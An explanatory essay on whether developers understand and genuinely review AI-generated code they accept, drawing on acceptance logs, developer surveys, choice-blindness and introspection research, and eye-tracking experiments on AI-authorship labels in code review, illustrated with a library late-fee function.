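# Whether developers understand the AI-generated code they accept, and how to test it

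## What it means to accept, review and understand code

Until recently, people typed nearly all code themselves. Since the early 2020s, programmers have had tools that suggest code as they work, built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code. A suggestion can be anything from one completed line to a change across many files, and a developer accepts it by keeping it. Many teams then do code review, in which a second person examines the change before it joins the shared codebase.

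At some large companies, most new code is now AI-generated. In April 2026 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that 75 percent of the company's new code was AI-generated and "approved by engineers", according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. The share was 25 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in the fall of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Snap puts its own share at 65 percent, and Meta expects 65 percent of its engineers to use AI for more than three quarters of the code they commit, according to a trade-press article, *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated*. These are the companies' own figures, and they count different things. Pichai has since called the 75 percent "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches, as Hindustan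 Times reported in *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. The phrase "approved by engineers" matters more for human oversight, and it shows that somebody consented to the code but not whether anybody read it or could explain it.

### One function from suggestion to merge

Take a public library with the following rule for overdue books. The first three days are free. A book that comes back later than that costs 50 cents for every day it is late, counted from the first day, up to a limit of 10 dollars. A developer types a comment asking for a function that computes the fee, and the tool proposes this:

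```python
def late_fee(days_late):
    if days_late <= 3:
        return 0
    return min(days_late * 0.50, 10.00)
```

The function returns zero if a book is three or fewer days late. Otherwise, it multiplies the number of days late by 0.50 and returns the result, up to a maximum of 10. The fee is 2 dollars for a book four days late and 10 dollars for one thirty days late.

In the simplest kind of tool, the suggestion appears as grey text after the cursor, and the developer can read it before she presses the key that accepts it. After accepting it, she can reread it, try it on a few numbers and edit it. She then commits the change, which records it in the project's history, and opens a pull request, which submits it for review and merging. Writing the pull request's description gives her another chance to check the change, because she has to state what it does. Automated tests run, and a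 reviewer sees the new lines next to the old ones and either asks for corrections or approves. Somebody then merges the change into the shared codebase. After that, the next people who could notice a mistake are the library's borrowers and whoever changes the function later.

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands itself while the user prompts and reviews. Using one removes several of these occasions. The developer may first see `late_fee` as four lines in a finished change of several hundred lines. If she works alone, or if her team lets authors merge their own changes, her acceptance is also the last human check.

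Pressing a key to accept a suggestion is poor evidence that a developer has read it, even when the tool shows each suggestion separately, because developers sometimes accept code first and read it afterwards. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) documented this habit among 21 programmers using the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, an early tool that showed suggestions as grey text. Each programmer worked on a task for up to twenty minutes, then immediately reviewed a screen recording and labelled every segment with what they had been doing. One of the twelve labels, "deferring thought for later", meant accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it and planning to verify it afterwards. The programmers applied it to 61 segments. The paper gives two motives for deferring. Accepted code has colour highlighting, which makes it easier to read, and when a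 tool proposes a program line by line, the first line often can't be judged until later ones appear.

When programmers accepted a suggestion and deferred verifying it, they verified it immediately afterward 53.2 percent of the time. The probability that they edited a deferred suggestion was 0.53, compared with 0.18 for suggestions they had verified first. Including checks made after acceptance raised the average verification time for a deferred suggestion from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds, so a log that stops timing at acceptance misses most of the verification. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that deferral inflates acceptance rates, and they recommend counting the suggestions that remain in the code after a period such as ten minutes. That is a better measure of what developers keep, though code can also remain because nobody looked at it again. The frequencies are a poor guide to current use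 because eleven of the 21 participants had never used Copilot before, the researchers chose the tasks, and the tool is now four years old.

A participant in the study by Mozannar and colleagues wanted to find the two most strongly correlated features in a data set and had already computed a correlation matrix, a square table of the correlations between features. The participant asked Copilot for "the two features most correlated" and accepted a line that finds every position where the table holds its largest value. But each feature correlates perfectly with itself, so the line returns the table's diagonal. Mozannar and colleagues print the exchange to illustrate how programmers reword their requests, and do not mention the error. In a screenshot elsewhere in the paper, apparently from the same session, Copilot proposes a line that would set the diagonal to zero, so the participant may well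 have noticed the problem later. The faulty line would still count as a success in a log of acceptances.

### Four claims about one approval

Suppose that a reviewer, Dana, approves `late_fee`. Someone who takes comfort in her approval could have any of four claims in mind:

1. The function is correct.
2. Dana understands the function.
3. The reason Dana gives for approving it is what led her to approve it.
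4. Dana would have rejected a faulty version.

People tend to run these together, and each of them can be true while the other three are false.

Code can be correct even when the developer who accepted it neither reviewed nor understood it. Suppose Dana scrolls past the function, approves it, and says afterwards that she checked the boundary at three days, though she didn't. The function happens to be right, but she could not explain it. She would have approved a version with `<` in place of `<=` just as readily, and that version charges 1.50 for a book exactly three days late.

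The remaining cases keep the same code and change the library's rule. The fee now starts on the fourth day, so a book four days late should cost 50 cents. The function still charges 2 dollars, which is wrong. Dana may understand the code well enough to trace every line and find the error herself if a colleague sat her down with the rule. But when the pull request came in, she saw that the automated tests had passed and approved it. Understanding is an ability, and her approval does not show that she used it. She would have let other faults through in the same way, and if she now says she checked the arithmetic, her stated reason for approving is false.

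A reviewer can also accurately state a bad reason for approving code. "The tests passed and I had a meeting" may be exactly why Dana approved a function that she does not understand and that overcharges borrowers. A reviewer who routinely approves code for that reason will let through most faults that the tests miss.

To be testable, the claim about rejection has to name a specific fault. If it means that Dana would have rejected *any* faulty version, then together with her approval it entails that the function is correct, so the claims are no longer independent. No experiment could establish that claim either, since a function can be wrong in endless ways. Suppose the project has a single automated test, which checks that a book three days late is free, and Dana never approves a change with a failing test. She would then have rejected the version with `<` without understanding any of the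 code. She would also have approved the version that overcharges on the fourth day, and she might sincerely attribute her approval to the clarity of the code.

The four claims may still be related in practice. A reviewer who understands code will probably catch more of its faults, though how many more has to be measured. But each claim needs its own kind of evidence. To establish that code is correct, somebody has to compare what it does with the rule it is supposed to implement. To establish that a person understands it, researchers have to ask questions that the person can get wrong. An interview alone cannot confirm a stated reason, because people will fluently explain choices they did not make. To test whether reviewers reject faulty code, researchers add errors to it, called seeded defects, and compute the detection rate, which is the share of those defects that reviewers find.

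### Levels of comprehension

Comprehension here means how well a person can infer what code does and why, judged against the task at hand. It comes in degrees, and tests differ in how much they require. Below are five levels, each with a question about `late_fee` under the library's original rule.

| Level | Question | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Locating code | Which line enforces the 10-dollar limit? | The last one, through `min`. |
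| Stating its purpose | What is the function for? | It computes the fee for an overdue book, with free days and an upper limit. |
| Tracing | What does it return for 4, and for 30? | 2.00 and 10.00. |
| Predicting the effect of a change | What happens if `<=` becomes `<`? | A book exactly three days late costs 1.50 instead of nothing. Other whole numbers of days give the same fee as before. |
| Giving the rationale | Why does it charge for all the days, and not only for those after the third? | Because the library counts from the first day once the free period has passed. |

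The levels are not strictly ordered. A person can make a fair guess at the purpose from the name `late_fee` alone, and AI-written code often has helpful names and comments, so stating the purpose correctly is weak evidence of having read the body. A person can also trace the code by working patiently through the arithmetic, without knowing what the code is for. Predicting the effect of a change is harder to fake, and it is close to what a developer has to do when the library changes its late-fee rule. The edit in the table, which swaps one comparison operator for another, is also a typical mutation, a small standard change that researchers make to introduce a defect on purpose.

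Unlike the other questions, a rationale question cannot be answered from the four lines alone; the developer has to know the rule. If she typed only "add late fees" into an AI tool, she never chose between the two ways of counting days, but accepted the one in the tool's output. Asking her why the code counts from the first day may therefore reveal no human decision, but it can still show whether she can justify the choice now and whether she knew there was one.

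### Over-reliance, automation bias and cognitive debt

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that one would have rejected or corrected after adequate checking. Dana over-relies if she accepts a function that overcharges and would have caught the error by checking adequately, but not if the function is correct, however careless she was. A researcher measuring over-reliance therefore needs to include some incorrect suggestions.

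Many such cases result from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and miss what it gets wrong or leaves out. Omissions are harder for a code reviewer to catch than errors. If the library exempts children from fees but `late_fee` doesn't, reading the code carefully won't show Dana the missing exemption, because none of the lines is faulty.

Cognitive debt, or comprehension debt, is the gap between how well people understand software and how well their work requires them to understand it. It can grow even when every accepted suggestion is correct. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, credits the term comprehension debt to Jason Gorman and contrasts it with the older idea of technical debt, the accumulated consequences of expedient decisions in building software. People and tools can inspect technical debt in the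 code, but comprehension debt is a gap in people's knowledge, so a codebase can pass all its tests while nobody on the team can change it safely.

Ahmad studied how such debt builds up among 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden. In teams of four to six, they spent eight weeks building an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting. The course did not restrict AI tools, and the students wrote 621 diary entries, which did not count towards their grades. The most direct pattern Ahmad found was that students put generated code into the project without knowing why it worked. They would paste a complete layout file into ChatGPT, describe the arrangement they wanted, and use the file that came back. This caused problems later in the project, when the code needed changing. One student reported having "a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax of language".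 Others did the opposite, including one who rewrote generated code and made sure they understood it before using it.

Ahmad also points out that telling students to verify AI output is of little use by itself, since checking it takes knowledge of the subject and students often turn to AI because they lack that knowledge. The diaries are good evidence that these patterns occur and of how they unfold, but they do not show how common the patterns are, because Ahmad illustrates them with quotations and does not report how many students showed each one. The figure of 621 covers the whole collection, and most of the entries may have nothing to do with accepting code that the writer did not understand.

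### What developers report about themselves

The two most relevant surveys of how often developers check AI-generated code come from companies that sell ways to check code. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) draws on an October 2025 survey of 1,149 people who use AI in their work, most of them software engineers. They estimated that 42 percent of the code they committed was AI-generated or substantially AI-assisted. Of the respondents, 96 percent did not fully trust such code to work correctly, and 61 percent agreed that it often "looks correct but isn't reliable". Yet only 48 percent completely agreed that they always check it before committing.

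ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* turned this last figure into a headline saying that nearly half of developers do not check AI-generated code. The answers do not support that, because another 27 percent somewhat agreed that they always check, and these developers presumably check most of the time. Another 11 percent were neutral, and 14 percent disagreed to some degree. It is also unclear from the survey what respondents counted as checking, which could be anything from a glance to an hour of testing. Of the respondents, 38 percent said reviewing AI-generated code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's, and 27 percent said it took less.

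In the other survey, TestMu AI, which sells software-testing tools, asked about understanding directly. It polled its own user community between July and October 2026 and announced the result in *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026). The 81 percent refers to AI-generated code *or tests*, but the company's headline and press coverage such as TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* mention only code. Among developers the figure was 93 percent. A German summary, ap Verlag's *81 Prozent liefern Code aus, den sie nicht verstehen*, breaks down the total: 19 percent merge such output regularly and 33 percent occasionally, which leaves 29 percent who have done it more rarely. The 19 percent is more telling than the total, because "not fully understood" is a low bar and plenty of developers would presumably say the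 same of code their colleagues wrote.

According to the summary by ap Verlag, among teams in which a person approves every AI-generated test, the share that had merged output they did not fully understand was again 81 percent. The question asks whether this had ever happened, so it does not distinguish teams that did it once from teams that do it every week, and approval may still make it less frequent. But in most of these teams, requiring a person to approve every test had not ensured that people understood everything they merged.

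## Choice blindness: people explaining choices they did not make

If a colleague asks Dana why she approved `late_fee`, she will probably have an answer. The colleague can't easily check whether it describes what led her to approve the code, because nobody else can observe her thinking. In 2005 psychologists found a way to catch some false answers by secretly replacing what people had chosen with what they had turned down, then asking them to explain the choice. Most people explained it without objecting. The researchers used the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice that an outcome differs from one's own choice.

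### The face experiment

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. For six pairs, the experimenter also asked them why. In three of those six, participants gave their reasons while looking at the face they had turned down.

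The experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs. He held up two, each with a second card hidden behind it that showed the other face. After the participant pointed to one, he laid both face down and slid the card hidden behind the chosen photograph across the table, covering the chosen photograph with his sleeve. About two seconds later, the participant picked up the card and began to explain the choice.

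The researchers excluded two participants who saw through a badly performed trick, leaving 354 swapped trials. Participants gave some sign of noticing in 46 of them, or 13 percent. At the end, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, revealed the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed pick out the swapped photographs. Including these later detections, participants noticed no more than 26 percent of the swaps. Some participants had only two or five seconds to look at each pair. Those with unlimited time noticed more often, but still caught no more than 27 percent on the spot when the two faces were dissimilar.

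Participants gave similar reasons for swapped faces and for faces they had chosen. The answers were about the same length, and raters who did not know which answers followed a swap found them equally detailed, emotional and confident. The one clear difference was that participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, though only in 5 percent of those answers. Some reasons given after a swap could apply only to the face in the participant's hand, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde woman. Others could apply only to the original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn.

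Someone who chose a blonde woman cannot have chosen her for her dark hair, so at least some of these reasons were false. Johansson and colleagues point out that a radical reader might also suspect the reasons people gave for their real choices. The experiment leaves open whether those were false, but it shows that a listener could not have told true reasons from invented ones by how detailed or confident they sounded.

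### Inferring a reason instead of observing it

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had already offered a possible explanation for such answers in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people often cannot observe the mental processes behind their choices. When asked for a reason, people infer what would plausibly lead someone to make that choice, and report that. Their explanations are therefore right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

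In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it.

Nisbett and Wilson also draw on an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, whose participants had to grab two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. All of this group credited the twirled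 weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

These demonstrations show that such errors happen, but are a poor guide to how often. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations for their studies largely because they expected people to be wrong. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that the data were open to demand characteristics, which are cues that suggest to participants how they should respond.

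More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might know that she felt each pair in turn and chose the last, without knowing that its position made it seem better. This distinction is useful for code review. Dana may correctly remember that she read the tests, skimmed the function and approved it, but not know that she skimmed because a senior colleague had written the change. Her account of what she did would then be more trustworthy than her account of why she did it.

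### Did people really fail to notice?

A participant may also notice a swap and keep quiet, out of politeness or because she thinks she made a mistake. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with a computer version of the experiment. Forty-one people each made 30 choices between pairs of colour photographs, and after eight of these the program showed them the picture they had not chosen. They objected in 56 percent of these trials. Afterwards the researchers told participants that some pictures had been swapped and gave them a sheet showing all the pairs. Participants correctly picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had not clearly objected to.

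Ten participants never objected during the experiment, but all ten said afterwards that they had noticed swaps. Nine had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had still given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. On average, pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when the participant did not object.

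Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps without reporting them. The evidence is strong for the colour photographs but weaker for faces. In their second experiment, 23 people chose between greyscale photographs of women's faces, and afterwards identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported at the time. Grassi and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar faces are easy to forget, which is plausible, but people who forget a face quickly may also fail to notice the swap. The 13 percent from 2005 is best read as the share of swaps to which people visibly reacted. Some participants probably noticed other swaps without reacting, but nobody knows how many.

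If many people do notice the swap, we can learn less about self-knowledge from choice blindness than its discoverers thought. But it is just as much a problem for anyone who relies on stated reasons, because a participant who knows the picture is wrong and explains it anyway still gives a fluent reason for a choice she did not make.

Similar options and low stakes might also explain part of the effect. Someone who barely prefers one face has little reason to defend her choice and may change her mind. In the 2005 experiment, the similarity of the faces made no difference to how often people noticed the swap. But in the second experiment by Grassi and colleagues, people objected less often when the two faces were similarly attractive, and more often when they were confident in their choice. The researchers also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught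 about 85 percent of swaps.

The evidence on stakes is less consistent. A chance to win a shopping coupon made no detectable difference in the experiment with colour photographs, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports the negative finding stated in its title. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a Lund University dissertation, reports that supermarket shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps when researchers switched jams and teas they had just tasted or smelled. A routine change to an unfamiliar part of a codebase may be more like these jams than like a favourite chocolate bar. A developer who has argued for a week about the design of her own module would presumably notice if somebody attributed the opposite decision to her.

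### When people report their reasons accurately

People can describe some of their choices very well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the actual choices.

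The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Many participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations fell only slightly without them, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The researchers also showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for accurate guesses about the weights. These observers were less accurate than the participants, which is evidence against the idea that people know their own reasons only by inferring them, as an onlooker would.

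This result is compatible with the stocking study. The participants who chose homes had a labelled list of everything that could matter, and they weighed it deliberately a hundred times. The shoppers had no such list, and would probably not have included position if they had written one. A reviewer who works through explicit criteria, such as whether the code follows the fee rule and whether the tests cover the limit, is in a situation more like that of the participants who chose homes, who reported accurately. But a list does not help her report an influence that is missing from it, such as fatigue or the name of the code's author.

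### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a related error, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works in far more detail than they do. They had participants rate their understanding of devices such as sewing machines and can openers on a seven-point scale. Participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. They gave another rating after answering a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism. On average, people rated their understanding lower once they had tried to explain.

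This is partly because people know what a can opener is for and have watched it work, and they mistake this for knowing how turning the handle cuts the lid. They rarely have to explain it, so they rarely notice what they don't know. Writing down the steps makes them notice, because they have to explain how each step causes the next.

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis (2026) suggests that the illusion could extend to algorithms, data structures and software architecture. Programmers who work without AI on unfamiliar code have to understand it to make progress, so the work tests their understanding. But a reviewer can accept an AI-generated change that has passed its automated tests without finding out whether she understands it. Spinellis bases this argument on research on household devices and offers no experiment with code,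 but it fits even a function as short as `late_fee`. Dana may feel sure that she understands "three free days, then 50 cents a day", and realise only when she works through the fourth day that the fee jumps from nothing to 2 dollars.

### What a reviewer's reason is evidence of

Asking Dana how `late_fee` works is a fair test of her understanding, because her answer can be checked against the code. Asking her why she approved it is a much weaker test of what led to the approval. If she answers that the function handles the upper limit neatly, she has shown that she can justify the approval from the code in front of her, but she may not have noticed the limit until she was asked.

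The order of events sometimes shows that a developer's stated reason for accepting code was not her actual reason. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, some developers accepted code before they had read it properly. A detail that a developer finds only after accepting the code cannot be why she accepted it, even if she sincerely says it was. It may still be a good reason to keep the code.

### A swap test for code

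Nobody appears to have published a choice-blindness experiment with code. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) comes closest, using short answers written by AI systems. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better answer in 20 pairs, a task AI companies use to collect preferences for training models. For four of the pairs, participants next saw a page that presented the rejected answer as their choice and requested a justification. They objected to only 9 percent of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that used the planet Venus to explain Lucifer's title "morning star", then praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, as specific and accurate.

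As with the photographs, participants who didn't object may still have noticed the swap. Nine who never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that this makes no difference to AI training, because the companies record only which answer a person selected. But it matters a great deal for what we can conclude from the result about people's knowledge of their own reasons. Many of the choices may also have been close, since participants agreed with the existing preference labels for these pairs only 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

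A version for code could run as follows:

1. A reviewer sees pairs of AI-written changes, each pair for the same task. She approves one change, rejects the other and rates her confidence.
2. After a short break, the experimenter shows her a series of changes, says that she approved each of them, and asks why. Most of them she did approve, but a few she rejected.
3. Every page has a button for reporting that the record is wrong, and the instructions mention that records sometimes contain errors. This makes it less awkward to object.
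4. At the end, she sees all the pairs again and marks the changes she originally approved. Her answers help to separate swaps that she noticed in silence from decisions that she forgot.
5. Raters who do not know which changes were swaps sort her reasons by whether they fit only the change on the screen, only the other one, or both.

Suppose one pair contains `late_fee` and a version that charges only for the days after the third. Dana approves `late_fee` because the library's rule counts from the first day. Half an hour later, the experimenter shows her the other version as the one she approved. If she says she liked that it "only charges for the days past the free period", that reason cannot explain her choice, because she rejected the code that does this. She would also be defending an error she had avoided. Pairs like this, where one change breaks a stated rule, are the most informative,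 because a reviewer can reasonably be indifferent between two correct versions.

The experiment should use a practice project, so that no rejected change reaches real users, and the researchers should explain the deception afterwards. If reviewers often justified the swapped changes, and raters could not tell those reasons from the ones given for real approvals, a convincing answer in an interview would be poor evidence of what caused an approval. If reviewers nearly always objected, that would show they remember their decisions, but the reasons they gave for real approvals could still be wrong. To check those reasons, researchers need evidence from the review itself, such as a recording of where the reviewer looked.

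## An eye-tracking experiment: what reviewers say and what they do

An eye tracker records where on a screen a person looks over time. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used one to find out whether programmers review code differently when they believe an AI system wrote it. They then interviewed the same programmers about how they had reviewed the code, so the programmers' accounts can be compared with their eye movements.

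### Human-written code with an AI label

The 32 participants worked at 20 organisations in two European countries and had an average of seven years of experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, and had up to ten minutes per file. They wrote comments and either approved the change or requested corrections. The researchers told them to imagine a company that let its developers generate code with a chatbot called CodeForgeAI, as long as they labelled the result.

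CodeForgeAI did not exist, and people had written all of the code for two large open-source projects before October 2021. The researchers chose seven segments of 2 to 25 lines and labelled each one as AI-generated for half of the participants. Everyone saw two files with labels and two without. Because both halves saw the same code, the code itself could not explain a difference in how long they looked at a segment.

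The label was a comment above the segment with the tool's name, a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The editor highlighted the label and the segment together.

Khojah and colleagues also planted faults in the files, such as a wrong variable or function call, along with poor style such as duplicated code. But they told participants that performance would not be assessed, and they did not measure who found the faults. The experiment can therefore show how long people looked at code, but not whether they would have stopped a faulty change.

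### What eye movements measure

When people read, their eyes alternate between pauses and jumps. A pause of more than 200 milliseconds is called a fixation, and researchers assume that the reader is processing whatever is at that spot. Khojah and colleagues used the total fixation time on a segment to measure how long someone spent reviewing it. The jumps between fixations are called saccades. Short saccades suggest close reading and long ones suggest scanning or skipping, so the team used saccade length to measure thoroughness.

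Suppose Dana reviews `late_fee` by reading each of its four lines from left to right. Her eyes make many short jumps. If she only glances at the function's name and then at the last line, they make a few long ones. If she reads the whole function carefully twice instead of once, her fixation time doubles, but the average length of her jumps barely changes. So saccade length can't detect rereading, which is a good way to be thorough.

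### Longer looks, similar jumps

Participants fixated on code with the AI label for an estimated 39 percent longer or so, with a 95 percent credible interval from about 9 to 75 percent. If the statistical model is right, the true value has a 95 percent probability of lying in that range. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.56. The overall figure is rough because the effect varied between segments.

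The paper's figure of "up to 60%" comes from one 25-line segment, on which reviewers spent about 15 extra seconds. On a six-line segment with nested conditions they spent about 5 extra seconds, an increase of a third. The label made almost no difference to review time on the shortest and simplest segments. Khojah and colleagues infer that the label adds more review time as code gets more complex, and they worry about AI-generated pull requests that span many files. But they tested only seven segments, none longer than 25 lines, and reviewers faced with several hundred labelled lines might well start to skim.

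The label had no detectable effect on saccade length. The estimate was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so the data are compatible with saccades that were slightly shorter or up to about a tenth longer.

Khojah and colleagues attribute the differences solely to what reviewers believed about the code's origin, because humans wrote all of it. I would accept this more readily if the label had only said "AI-generated", but it also highlighted the code and displayed a prompt, which gave reviewers something to compare the code with. One labelled function converts Celsius to kelvin, as its prompt requests, but its built-in description says that it converts to Fahrenheit. A reviewer who reads the prompt has an extra reason to re-examine the function, whoever they believe wrote it. A fairer comparison would show the other reviewers the same highlighting and request, but tell them that a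 human colleague had written the code from that request.

### Comparing the interviews with the recordings

In the interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code. One explained, "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code." The other 12 said they had looked for different things in each. Those who trusted AI more expected the logic to be sound and checked readability and consistency with the rest of the project. Those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic, and one developer worried about errors that would get past automated tests.

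Fourteen participants said they had used the displayed prompt. Five treated it as a requirement that the code had to meet, seven as documentation that explained the code, and two as both. Here the recordings match what they said. People who checked the code against the prompt looked back and forth between the two, while those who used it as documentation generally read it first and then the code. These accounts describe what people did, which they may report more reliably than why they did it.

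Khojah and colleagues nevertheless see a gap between intention and behaviour. Many participants said they had reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings showed only that they had looked at it for longer. The researchers conclude that participants spent more time on this code without scrutinising it more closely. That conclusion depends on saccade length being a good measure of scrutiny. Someone who read a labelled function twice, or stopped to work out what a condition did, would have been more thorough, but her saccades could still be the same length.

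They also conclude, on weaker evidence, that reviewers who reported no change felt an "unconscious attentional pull" toward labelled code. Their estimate of longer fixations covers all 32 participants, and they give no separate estimate for the 20 who said their criteria had stayed the same. One reviewer they quote in support said they would glance at such code in case it was "doing something absolutely stupid", so that reviewer was evidently aware of the extra attention. A reviewer can also look at a segment for longer while judging it by the same criteria.

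Individual recordings can't show whether a label changed how someone reviewed a file, because nobody reviewed the same file both with and without labels. A test manager who trusted AI said they paid little attention to AI-labelled code unless they had time to spare, yet they spent longer on their two labelled files than on the other two. Perhaps the label made them pay more attention despite what they said, or perhaps the labelled files were harder.

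A clearer mismatch comes from a 2019 eye-tracking study by Denae Ford and colleagues, which Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) describe in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*. Every participant looked at the author's profile picture while judging a pull request, but only 2 percent reported doing so. Looking at the picture may not have affected their decisions, but nearly all of them would have given an interviewer an incomplete account of what they had looked at.

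### Whether a label changes the outcome

An earlier experiment did measure whether people dealt with faults. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java projects containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot. They told only 14 participants where the code came from, and 11 of the other 14 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI system wrote it.

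The informed group fixed 57.7 percent of the bugs, compared with 44.6 percent for the uninformed group. Informed participants also had about 23 percent more fixation time and reported more effort. Both groups saw the prompts as comments in the code, so this comparison isolates the effect of knowing the code's origin better than Khojah and colleagues' comparison does.

The experiment is still weak evidence that labels help people fix code. The difference in bug fixing barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), and Tang and colleagues ran many tests. Participants could also use Copilot for the repairs, and the informed group seems to have used it more, which might explain some of their success. Sample records in the paper date from late 2022, when 20 of the 28 participants had never used Copilot. A warning that code came from an unfamiliar tool may have affected them more than it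 would affect developers who now use such tools every day.

Two larger experiments found that labels about AI use had no effect on reviewers' judgements. Butler and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review four short pieces of code. The description of each change included a sentence stating whether the author had used AI to help generate the code. On average, the stated use of AI made no detectable difference to how engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left. Engineers did rate identical code as better when it supposedly came from a principal engineer than when it supposedly came from a junior one. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. Some may also have missed the sentence about AI, since it was not highlighted and the researchers did not check whether each person had noticed it.

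In the other experiment, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision labelled as written by a human or by AI. According to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. A label could make people look longer without changing what they approve, although the longer looks and the unchanged decisions come from different experiments.

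Older results do show a penalty for machine-written code. In an experiment with 37 students, Yu Huang and colleagues found that reviewers accepted changes somewhat less often when the label named a machine as the author. The machine was an automatic repair tool that predated current language models and worked without a human author. At a large Chinese technology company, a team led by P. J. Gai found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9 percent less competent, but reviewers who had adopted AI themselves showed almost no penalty. Familiarity with AI may therefore explain why the Microsoft engineers showed none.

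Reviewers describe themselves as stricter than these newer experiments suggest. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1 percent said they required more evidence for AI-authored pull requests than for human ones. If doubts remained, 43.9 percent would block an AI-authored change, and 19.4 percent would block a human-authored one. Reviewers may be less strict in practice than they intend to be. But the survey also covered a different situation from the one the Microsoft engineers faced. It asked about changes produced largely by an AI system, where it could be unclear who understood the code. For the Microsoft engineers, every change had a named human author who had only used AI for help.

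### Habit or better suggestions?

Laboratory recordings of a few dozen people cannot show what drives acceptance in daily work. Company logs cover far more decisions but hold much less information about each one. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed six months of logs from 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. Their abstract reports 66,329 suggestions, but the data they describe add up to 66,239. The tool displayed each suggestion as grey text, and the log recorded whether the developer accepted it.

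Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted a larger share of suggestions over the previous seven days, and if people on the same project had too. Jiang and colleagues used these histories and ten other features to train a small program that predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion before seeing it. The program was right 97.3 percent of the time, but its reported error rates imply that developers accepted only about a tenth of the suggestions in the test, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90 percent of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, where guessing would score 50 percent, the program scored 92.2 percent.

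The program does well without any measure of whether the code is correct, and it could do so whether people accept code out of habit or because the code is useful. Suppose Ana accepted 30 of her last 100 suggestions and Ben accepted 10 of his. Perhaps each received 10 useful suggestions, and Ana accepted 20 others without good reason. Or perhaps Ana builds routine web forms, which the tool handles well, and received 30 useful suggestions, while Ben maintains an unusual internal library and received 10. In that case, each accepted exactly the useful ones. Either way, we could correctly predict from their records that Ana will accept more than Ben next week.

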